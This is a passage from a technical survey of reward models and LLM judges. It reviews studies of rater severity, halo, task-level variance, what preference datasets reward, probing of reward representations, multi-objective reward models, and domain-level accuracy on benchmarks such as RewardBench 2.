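On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient language model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all the models' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. On the English tasks, each essay's two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the language models differed from one another by 15% to 33%.

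For a reward model, changes in severity from one kind of task to another matter more than overall severity, because adding the same constant to every score is harmless. The Portuguese essays answered eight different prompts, and a language model that graded strictly was about equally strict on all eight. Differences in how severely a model treated each prompt made up only 1.0% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in overall severity.

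Severity moved much more between the Portuguese and English essays, by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged 5 of the 11 language models. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to testing for offsets across tasks, but the two collections also differ in language, genre, rubric and human raters. Changing the rubric alone shifted severity by a similar amount, −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, when the models gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones.

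The audit also provides some evidence on slopes. On the Portuguese essays, the language models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact, since the essays with the highest human marks include some that the human marker overrated. Sunkavalli avoided the artefact on the English essays by sorting them by one person's marks and comparing the language models' scores with another person's marks. The language models compressed the human scale on two of the four tasks, didn't compress it on a third, and stretched it on the fourth. If the human marks are comparable across tasks, metric invariance fails. But each task had its own rubric and marking scale, so the human markers may have changed their standards instead. Sunkavalli describes this analysis as exploratory.

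The audit also examined halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression influences scores that are meant to be separate. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after the Rasch model had accounted for essay quality and rater severity. The registered comparison suggested more halo in the language models, which averaged .26 on the Portuguese essays, while trained people ranged from about 0 to .26 on two of the English tasks. But the result reversed when the language models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people. The models' median halo was .19 on one task and .37 on the other, compared with .36 to .59 for the people. The human figures had risen only because the second analysis fitted people and language models together. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved.

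A reward model that gives a single score can't show halo, but halo matters when researchers test that model against a language model's ratings. Ratings that the language model gives in one response share an impression, so they provide less information than the same number of independent measurements. Asking for each rating separately cut the median halo from .31 to .16.

Newer versions of a language model could also be much stricter or more lenient than older ones. In five comparisons, severity changed by between 19 and 133 points, in both directions. Agreement with the human marks also changed in four of the five, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change. A reward model with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, but retraining can shift its scores because the pairwise loss doesn't keep them at their old level. A threshold chosen for the old model may therefore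 not suit the new one.

### Variation between writing tasks

Generalizability theory is another way to look for changes in severity. It divides the variance in scores into parts due to the people tested, the tasks, the raters and each combination of these. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese, who each wrote two stories based on pictures and replied to two emails. Two trained people and seven language models scored every text from 0 to 6.

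The task-by-rater variance shows how much a rater's severity changes from one task to another. For the language models it was .070 for stories and .188 for emails, and for the human raters it was .000 and .004. The square roots of these variances show that the language models' severity varied by about 0.26 points between the two stories and 0.43 points between the two emails, while the human raters' severity varied by less than 0.1 points.

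These changes account for about 7% and 14% of the total variance in the language models' scores, far more than the 1.0% in Sunkavalli's audit. One possible reason is that Sunkavalli used the same rubric for all eight prompts, while Song and colleagues gave the language models separate instructions and sample answers for each task. The comparison is rough because Song and colleagues' study had only two tasks of each type and two human raters, and included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5.

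The usual measure of reliability in this theory, the generalizability coefficient, leaves such changes out. It is

variance between people / (variance between people + variance in how people rank across tasks and raters)

A rater who becomes stricter on one task lowers everyone's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. With two tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient for language models was .646 for stories and .514 for emails, compared with .755 and .719 for people. Counting changes in severity as error would lower the .514 only to about .48. So the language models were less reliable on emails mainly because they ranked the learners inconsistently. This is a more serious problem than a difference in severity, and adjusting each task's scores for severity would not fix it.

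### Where the errors fall

Two groups of raters can agree about quality on average and still disagree about which cases are hard to judge. Cong and colleagues studied this using 1,600 news summaries that people and 17 open-weight language models had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average distance between the actual ratings and those predicted by the corresponding Rasch model, which they call "residual hardness".

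Human raters' and language models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of .371, but the correlation for residual hardness was only .089. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven larger language models, the correlation for quality rose to .688, while the one for residual hardness was still only .092. Residuals averaged over a few people are noisy, and noise lowers correlations, so the true correlation for residual hardness may be higher.

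The differences between criteria are easier to interpret. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its residual was above the median for that group of raters.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The language models' ratings were least predictable for consistency, which requires comparing a summary's claims with the article. Similarly, a reward model might make larger errors on answers that need checking against a source than on answers where style matters most. This is only a hypothesis, because the study compared criteria for one kind of text, and none of the language models had more than 14 billion parameters. A large residual can also mean that the Rasch model is wrong rather than that the case is hard.

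### Studies in which models are the examinees

A study can find a lot of DIF without showing anything about the scores an evaluator gives. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 language models on the same questions in several languages. The questions came from MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, which covers subjects from medicine to the humanities and which the study used in seven languages. The language models are the examinees, the questions are the items, and the trait is the ability to answer them correctly.

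Dhar and colleagues fitted a Rasch model in each language to estimate each question's difficulty. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors. They then tested whether each of the other questions was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages. On average, they flagged 48.3% of the tested questions on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on both benchmarks, tied with Telugu on MGSM. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 76% or 24%.

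These percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors has DIF, the shares are about 36% and 24% of all questions. But the anchors came from the same data as the test, and a question with a stable ranking may still work differently across languages.

These results show that translation can change the difficulty of some questions more than others, so a benchmark for reward models may not measure the same skill after translation. But they don't show whether a reward model gives the same score to equally good answers in English and Swahili.

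Even a study of graders can treat them as examinees. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 language models label students' answers to science questions and recorded whether each label matched an expert's. The log-odds of a match are

ability of the grader − difficulty of the student's answer + adjustment for this grader on this question

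The adjustment resembles differential rater functioning, but it measures accuracy, not severity. A grader that is too lenient on a question and one that is too harsh could get the same adjustment if they are wrong equally often. Some weaknesses do seem to persist across datasets. In the study, the language models whose accuracy fell fastest on difficult answers in one dataset tended to be the same ones in another, with a correlation of .838. This kind of analysis could show where a reward model's rankings are least accurate, but not where its scores are too high.

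### From prompted judges to trained reward models

Some of a prompted judge's failures come from its instructions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the higher of two neighbouring categories fell by almost half. A standard reward model can't fail in that way, but it also has no written scale to keep its scores at the same level across prompts, so its offsets could vary more than a prompted judge's.

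Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared trained reward models with human ratings across prompts, so their study comes closer to a direct test than any study of prompted judges. They did not estimate separate offsets and slopes for different task domains.

The groups in the psychometric studies are also more alike than the domains a reward model scores. An essay in Portuguese and an essay in English have more in common than a program and a poem, and people already mark both essays on written scales. It would be surprising if severity varied between essay tasks but stayed constant between code, fiction and refusals. Still, none of the studies measured severity across those domains, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much it varies there.

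The expensive part of a direct test would be collecting human ratings to serve as the criterion, because people would have to rate programs, poems and refusals on one shared scale. Computing the scores would be affordable. Sunkavalli's audit took 110,571 calls to language models and cost about $460, and many reward models are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

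## Which qualities are rewarded in different datasets

Configural invariance fails if "better" means more accurate in one domain and funnier in another. Researchers have looked for such differences in the preference labels used to train reward models and inside the models themselves.

### Extracting features from preference labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, worked out what annotators reward in seven preference datasets, without deciding in advance which qualities to look for. Their method has four steps:

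1. Convert both answers in a pair to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each of these differences from a few features. Each dataset gets its own set of 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. Have a language model read pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the two don't match.
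4. Fit a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on each feature, with the difference in length as a control.

Movva and colleagues convert the regression weights to changes in win rate, which are easier to read. The features recover about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same labels, so they miss some of what annotators respond to.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. A dataset can measure a preference for or against humour only if one answer in a pair is sometimes funnier than the other. It expresses such a preference if the funnier answer tends to win or tends to lose.

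In both PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four answers expressing diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment. The two datasets would therefore yield different lists of features even if the same people had labelled both by the same standard. If a feature is missing from a dataset's list, its weight there is unknown and may not be zero.

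### Conflicting preferences

Some features do appear in several datasets, and annotators don't always agree about them. These are some of the effects that Movva and colleagues report, in percentage points of win rate:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
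| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |

The datasets differ most on refusals. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly declined a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. HH-RLHF annotators preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal, but they marked down answers that deflected, so even within one dataset, whether they favored not answering depended on the prompt.

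Movva and colleagues compared five datasets directly by having a language model judge 12 general features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM annotators disliked it more than any of the other 11 features.

Differences in annotator consistency can't explain these reversals, because they affect the size of the weights but not their signs. But the setting in which people read the answers might explain some of the reversals. Reddit readers can enjoy a joke and find advice elsewhere in the thread, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice and gets a joke has no other answer to read.

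These conflicts also affect reward models trained on the data. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Chatbot Arena labels and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. Its accuracy was 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same.

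This is good evidence that what counts as "better" differs between datasets, but weaker evidence that it differs between domains, because the datasets also differ in their annotators, instructions and sources of answers. Their subject matter varies too, in ways that their names don't show. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, classified users' claims in three of these datasets. Factual claims dominated HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment had relatively more claims about morality, relationships and the users themselves.

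The study also can't show whether reward models measure the same quality in code and poetry, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, before the analysis. Among the remaining prompts, annotators in every dataset preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting.

### Differences between topics in one dataset

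*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) comes closer to comparing domains. It compares topics, including computing questions, within Chatbot Arena, so the website and voting procedure stay the same. For each of 18,319 conversations, GPT-4o suggested reasons why the voter preferred the winning answer. The researchers grouped 4,469 distinct reasons into categories, and the 21 most common categories covered more than 89% of these reasons.

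The categories of reasons were the same for every topic, but how often each came up varied. For computer science and AI, the reasons were mostly accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and humour almost never came up. For the arts and humanities, humour, engagement and innovation were more common, while accuracy and clarity still came up, but less often than on the average topic.

One weakness is that GPT-4o supplied the reasons, which may only reflect an assumption that programmers care about accuracy and fiction readers about originality. Fifty people shown the same conversations endorsed GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing at someone else's motives.

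The frequencies also don't show how much weight people give each quality. Two pieces of code rarely differ in how funny they are, so humour would rarely explain a choice between them even if programmers valued it. In Movva and colleagues' terms, a preference for humour may not be measurable in the computing conversations.

An indicator with the same name in two domains may also measure different qualities. For example, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that "concise" often referred to short code in computing conversations.

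### Evidence for shared preferences

Other results suggest that people reward many of the same traits everywhere. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, started from a fixed list of traits. For each pair, a language model marked which answer showed more of a trait, and the researchers compared this with the annotator's choice. They measure the strength of a preference as

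strength = (2p − 1) × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait, and p is the share of those pairs in which the annotator chose the answer with more of it. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

On Chatbot Arena, structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11) had the greatest strength. PRISM gave similar results for verbosity, confidence and correctness, even though its conversations were about controversial topics. Tone was the exception, because PRISM annotators preferred more polite and less casual answers.

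This measure gives little weight to rare traits. Refusals had a strength of only −0.05 on Chatbot Arena, which looks small next to the 31 points in Movva and colleagues' analysis because one or both answers refuse in only about 9% of pairs. If relevance is 0.09, that strength means the refusing answer won only about one time in five. Two datasets can therefore look alike on most common traits and still differ completely on a rare but important one.

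Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all labelled the same 10,000 pairs. This removes differences in prompts and answers and leaves only the annotators. These are the five traits on which they differed most:

| Trait | Experts (one of two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
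| More concise | −0.26 | −0.32 | 1.2 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| More formal language | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

All the signs match, and four of the five ratios are nearly equal, roughly as we would expect if both kinds of annotator applied the same standard and GPT-4 Turbo applied it more consistently. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI annotators may follow simpler rules. Either way, the pattern looks more like a difference in slope than in construct.

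However, datasets may all reward a trait because they share a bias, rather than because it makes answers better. For example, annotators may prefer longer answers on every task because length looks like effort. The fixed list of qualities also leans towards style, so it could miss some that matter in only one dataset.

How much a conflict matters for configural invariance depends on the other weights. Suppose that each dataset's standard of quality is a weighted sum of features, which are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If the weights are w in one dataset and v in the other, the correlation between the two standards is

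(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (√(w₁² + w₂² + …) × √(v₁² + v₂² + …))

With invented weights for accuracy, structure and humour:

| Weights in dataset 1 | Weights in dataset 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.31 |

Halving every weight in one dataset changes only the slope of the line relating its scores to the other dataset's. Reversing the weight on humour in one dataset still leaves the two standards similar, as long as accuracy has much more weight than humour in both. But if humour outweighs accuracy in one dataset and counts against an answer in the other, the two standards have little in common. None of these studies reports a comparable figure for two real domains.

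### Whether labels are preferences at all

These analyses treat a choice as evidence of what the annotator values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no stable preference to report. Some give an answer because the task requires one, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

PRISM annotators score answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

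In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. 17% of the annotators' ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and an equivalent request 0.

When 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM were sorted by likely cause, 57% were attributed to the lack of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most labels reflect no real preference.

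Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They removed people rather than individual labels, and the annotators had rated prompts rather than competing answers, so the result doesn't show how many preference pairs would change. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

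They also write in their abstract that filtering shifts the average rating by over 13 points. In the detailed results, that figure is the gap in average rating between annotators with below-median and above-median inconsistency. If the two groups are equally large, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about half that.

The less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that the inconsistency is a bias and not just random error. But the limits of the scale could explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent and also gives the highest possible average.

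Unstable labels could lead a reward model to reward different qualities in different domains. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels to work reasonably well when one answer is clearly better, and to be less reliable for questions about values. If so, labels on whether a program runs would mostly reflect the program, while labels on political advice would depend more on the wording or the order of the answers. A reward model trained on both would learn a different mix of these influences in each domain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress during annotation also influences labels, but so far this is only a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

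### Probing reward models

A reward model may not learn everything in its labels, and it may learn things that no annotator intended. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models represent internally. They froze each reward model, took its internal state h at the end of an answer, and trained simple classifiers to predict from h how humans rated the answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. High accuracy for a quality means that h contains information about it.

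No reward model ranked near the top on all six. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may emphasise some qualities over others, or that the training method may not balance them well.

Small differences in rank may mean little. On the easier version of the test, five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is what would happen if most answers had the same label and the classifiers had learned to always predict it.

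A more basic limit is that a reward model may represent verbosity without rewarding it. A classifier could detect verbosity in h even if the last-layer weights w, which turn h into a score, ignore it. Huo and colleagues also measured how close an answer's internal state was to typical states for each quality, and treated closeness as a sign that the score relied on that quality. But closeness doesn't directly measure how much the score would change if the answer became, say, more verbose.

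They also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. They found correlations above 0.8 between the reward models' probing accuracy and the quality of the resulting language models. The reward models differed only in which of two language models they were built on and how much data they were trained on. More data could have improved both measures without one causing the other.

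### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for separate preferences in the internal states. For each of about 550,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's state from the chosen answer's. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can replace w in scoring answers.

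For a small reward model based on Gemma 2B, the first component was right on 73.5% of a general benchmark, about the same as an ordinary trained score (73.3%). This suggests that a general direction of quality works across many tasks, as configural invariance requires.

Other components did much better on particular criteria. In picking the more entertaining answer, the trained score was right 69% of the time and the best component 96%. For storytelling, the figures were 66% and 83%. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components after seeing the test results, which exaggerates the difference. But with about 80 examples, the best of 100 components guessing at random would typically be right only about 64% of the time, so luck alone can't explain the 96% result for humour.

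The researchers then estimated how much weight each of the 100 components should have for each kind of test. The weights for storytelling and humour were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.87. The weights for scientific rigour correlated negatively with those for storytelling (−0.35) and ordinary chat (−0.46). A single set of weights is therefore unlikely to suit all the criteria equally well.

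However, the tests for storytelling, humour and rigour each specified what to look for, so it isn't surprising that the funniest answer and the most rigorous one differ. The result would count against configural invariance only if people apply these different criteria when they judge ordinary answers in different domains. Luo and colleagues show that a reward model has the information needed to score domains differently, although its score uses the same w for all of them.

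### Reward models with named scores

Some developers make the weights depend on the prompt deliberately. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM, which first predicts 19 separate ratings of an answer and then combines them:

score = g₁(x) × r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) × r₁₉(x, y)

Here r₁ to r₁₉ are the predicted ratings, corrected to be uncorrelated with verbosity. The weights g₁ to g₁₉ are never negative, add up to 1 and depend only on the prompt x. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily for prompts that could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and helpfulness to count more for prompts that ask for help with mathematics.

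The model's documentation, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists the 19 ratings. Two are called helpfulness, each learned from a different dataset, and five apply to code, including style and readability. So ArmoRM isn't built on the assumption that one list of qualities fits every domain equally well.

Wang and colleagues report an overall benchmark score of 89.0 for ArmoRM, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model they built it from. Changing the weights may not account for all of the 5.4-point difference, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings and had the correction for verbosity.

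Weights that depend on the prompt can also create offsets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers in every domain average 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, and that these are the only two ratings. If a mathematics prompt weights them 0.9 and 0.1, its answers average 0.53 overall. If a risky prompt weights them 0.2 and 0.8, its answers average 0.74, which is 0.21 higher although the average ratings are the same. Preference pairs can't correct this or any other offset within a prompt.

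A reward model's scores for qualities such as "safety" and "helpfulness" may predict people's choices well on one dataset and poorly on another. An informal analysis by a single author tested each of one model's 19 scores on its own. To pass, a score had to pick the preferred answer at least 65% of the time and meet two further statistical criteria. Only 1 of the 19 passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2.

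The same score could therefore indicate preference well in one dataset and be useless in another. But this is weak evidence about ArmoRM, because some of the scores may be mislabelled. Several names in the analysis, including "engagement" and "relevance", don't appear in ArmoRM's official list. Mislabelling wouldn't change how many scores passed, but the possibility makes claims about particular qualities unreliable.

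The HH-RLHF result is also easy to explain, because the dataset mixes two criteria, safety and helpfulness. A score that measures safety perfectly could do badly on the pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness. Good results on HelpSteer2 are less surprising, because ArmoRM learned five of its ratings from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset that covers the same five qualities.

### When different weights are errors

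These studies can show that people or reward models weight a feature differently across datasets, but not, by themselves, whether that is a mistake. The same feature may improve a response in one domain and make it worse in another. For example, humour may improve a wedding speech but make a safety manual worse, so a reward model would be wrong to give it the same weight in both.

Psychologists distinguish between reflective indicators, which are effects of a trait, and formative indicators, which are components of it. Crying alone in one's room is a reflective indicator of depression, so if its slope (how steeply it rises with depression) differs between girls and boys, the item works differently for them. Humour and accuracy are closer to formative indicators, because they help make an answer good. Their weights can differ between domains even if the quality they contribute to is the same,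 such as the chance that a well-informed user would accept the answer.

Researchers can call a weight wrong only if they have a standard that doesn't come from the labels. Movva and colleagues could use a safety benchmark for refusals, but they had no such standard for jokes, and the preferences of Reddit users and PRISM annotators may both be reasonable.

A reward model can also learn a weight that fits its training data but misjudges answers to other questions. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Annotators were right to mark those answers down, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in an answer about recycling.

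A better comparison would have the same people judge several kinds of task under the same instructions, after the researchers had written down which qualities should matter in each. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset that partly fills this gap, with 317 million preference judgments on 42 tasks in seven domains, including mathematics, coding, creative writing and humour. However, the judges still differ between domains, because the judgments come from each field's own editors, juries and voters.

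## Accuracy and score levels by domain

Benchmarks for reward models usually report accuracy, the share of prompts on which a model gives its highest score to the answer labelled best. Many also split accuracy by domain, and the differences can be large. One leading reward model is right 97% of the time on safety prompts but only 66% on prompts with precise instructions. Accuracy depends on the benchmark's answers and labels as well as on the reward model, and it doesn't measure the level of the scores, so this gap alone doesn't show a failure of invariance.

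### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built each of their six domains differently. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The last column gives the lowest and highest results among the 21 leading models they list, some of which are prompted judges.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | Check on the labels | Results |
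|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them deliberate | Two language models had to agree | 67–87% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program | 35–66% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong results | Majority vote, then by hand | 62–90% |
| Safety | 450 | They help with a request that calls for refusal | Rubrics and people | 88–97% |
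| Focus | 495 | They are off-topic or unresponsive | By hand, for the method only | 81–98% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong replies to a question with several right ones | By hand | 67–91% |

The worst result on safety is 22 points above the best on precise instructions. How the domains were built could explain much of this gap. For Focus, a language model altered each prompt slightly, and the bad answers were written for the altered version. For precise instructions, the researchers checked by hand that following the rule hadn't made the good answer worse in other ways, so the four answers may differ in little more than whether they contain a forbidden letter. A reward model could have the same slope in both domains and still be less accurate on precise instructions.

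The results also depend on a reward model's training data and the language model it is built on. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one collection of preference data helped most with Focus and safety, and another with factuality. In mathematics the underlying language model mattered most, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 beat others with 70 billion parameters.

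Accuracy on the benchmark predicts success in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks. Accuracy was less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models, and those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark worked about equally well. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model or was trained on different prompts. Best-of-N sampling and accuracy both depend only on the order of scores within a prompt, so the high correlation is not evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

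Only the Ties domain takes the size of the scores into account. When a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score every right color above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones. Even this test only compares answers to the same prompt. A Stanford University database contains the results of 188 models on 1,824 items from the benchmark of Malik and colleagues. It records whether each model ranked the right answer first, not the scores, so nobody can use it to compare offsets.

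### One domain on several benchmarks

Recent results show how much a domain's accuracy depends on the benchmark. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. The version built on a DeepSeek model had these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 92.0% | 91.3% | 60.6% |
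| RewardBench | 84.1% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 70.2% | 79.2% | – |
| JudgeBench | – | 77.8% | 68.5% |

Code is by far the hardest domain on RM-Bench and one of the easiest on RewardBench. The evaluator is the same, so the 34-point difference must come from the prompts, answers and labels.

Prompts in the same domain can also call for opposite responses. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that RM-Bench's safety domain has 284 harmful requests that call for a refusal and 157 harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. If every pair contains one refusal and one helpful answer, a reward model that always preferred the refusal would be right on 64% of these prompts.

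Further training can sharply lower a judge's accuracy in one domain. In *VERA* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was right on 81% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts. After further training on general judgments and Arena votes, with no safety objective, its accuracy fell to 50%. One possible explanation is that Chatbot Arena voters mark down refusals, as Movva and colleagues found.

### Agreement with people's choices

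*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with people's votes on Arena prompts, excluding ties. One is Arena's own model, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, belongs to a public family that *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes as simple Bradley-Terry models trained on 26 million pairs.

| Domain | Arena's reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
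|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert questions | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The mathematics results rest on only 120 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of Arena's model runs from about 80% to 92%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain how much more accurate the model is on mathematics than on everyday requests, which have 376 pairs. Both reward models do best on mathematics, although they were trained on different data. This suggests that mathematics pairs are easier to judge or have more reliable labels, rather than that one of the models has an unusual scale.

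Unreliable labels could produce the whole gap between mathematics and coding. Suppose that a reward model picks the truly better answer 90% of the time in both domains, while voters pick it 97% of the time in mathematics and 80% in coding. If their errors are unrelated, the reward model agrees with the voters whenever both are right or both are wrong:

mathematics: 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.876

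coding: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.740

The voters' figures are invented, but the results almost match those of Arena's model.

Even with perfect labels, accuracy could differ between domains because the gap in quality between the answers differs. Suppose the score is q plus an error in both domains, and the error in the difference between two scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the better answer leads by 1.5 units of quality in mathematics and 0.5 in coding, the reward model picks it 93% of the time in mathematics and 69% in coding. Yet the model is fully invariant, because its offset, slope and error spread are the same in both domains.

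Annotators agree more about some qualities than others. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that several people had labelled. For 46% of the pairs, at least two annotators preferred opposite answers overall, but annotators agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of pairs, perhaps because both answers were usually harmless. Correctness ratings can be noisy too. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 42% of cases for correctness, almost as often as for helpfulness (43%).

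Li and colleagues also used the reward scores to rank 18 language models, but the ranking can't show whether offset or slope differs between domains. They standardised the scores within each domain, which removes differences in level. They then treated a lead of one standard deviation as log-odds of 1 in every domain, which assumes a common unit instead of testing for one.

### Specialised metrics as a check on the labels

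When a reward model has low accuracy in a domain, a second evaluator can help show whether the labels are the cause. If the second evaluator agrees with the same labels much more often, the labels can't be what limits the reward model's accuracy. Gehrmann compared metrics built for translation and summarisation in this way, but with prompted language models rather than reward models that output a score.

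The translation test used the harder pairs from a reward model benchmark. For English to Chinese, CometKiwi, a small specialised metric from 2022, picked the translation with the higher human rating in 86% of pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, so noisy labels do not explain all of GPT-4o's errors in that direction. For Chinese to English, GPT-4o did better, with 77% compared with 59% for CometKiwi.

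The second test asked whether a summary was supported by its article. The language models matched the human label 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with one another (73%). A metric trained for this task correlated at 0.59 with the human judgments, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for the language models, which suggests that the language models had not reached the limit set by the labels. However, the metric was trained on ratings from the same collection, so part of its advantage may come from fitting the raters' habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than people did, so agreement between automated judges is a poor guide to whether they are right.

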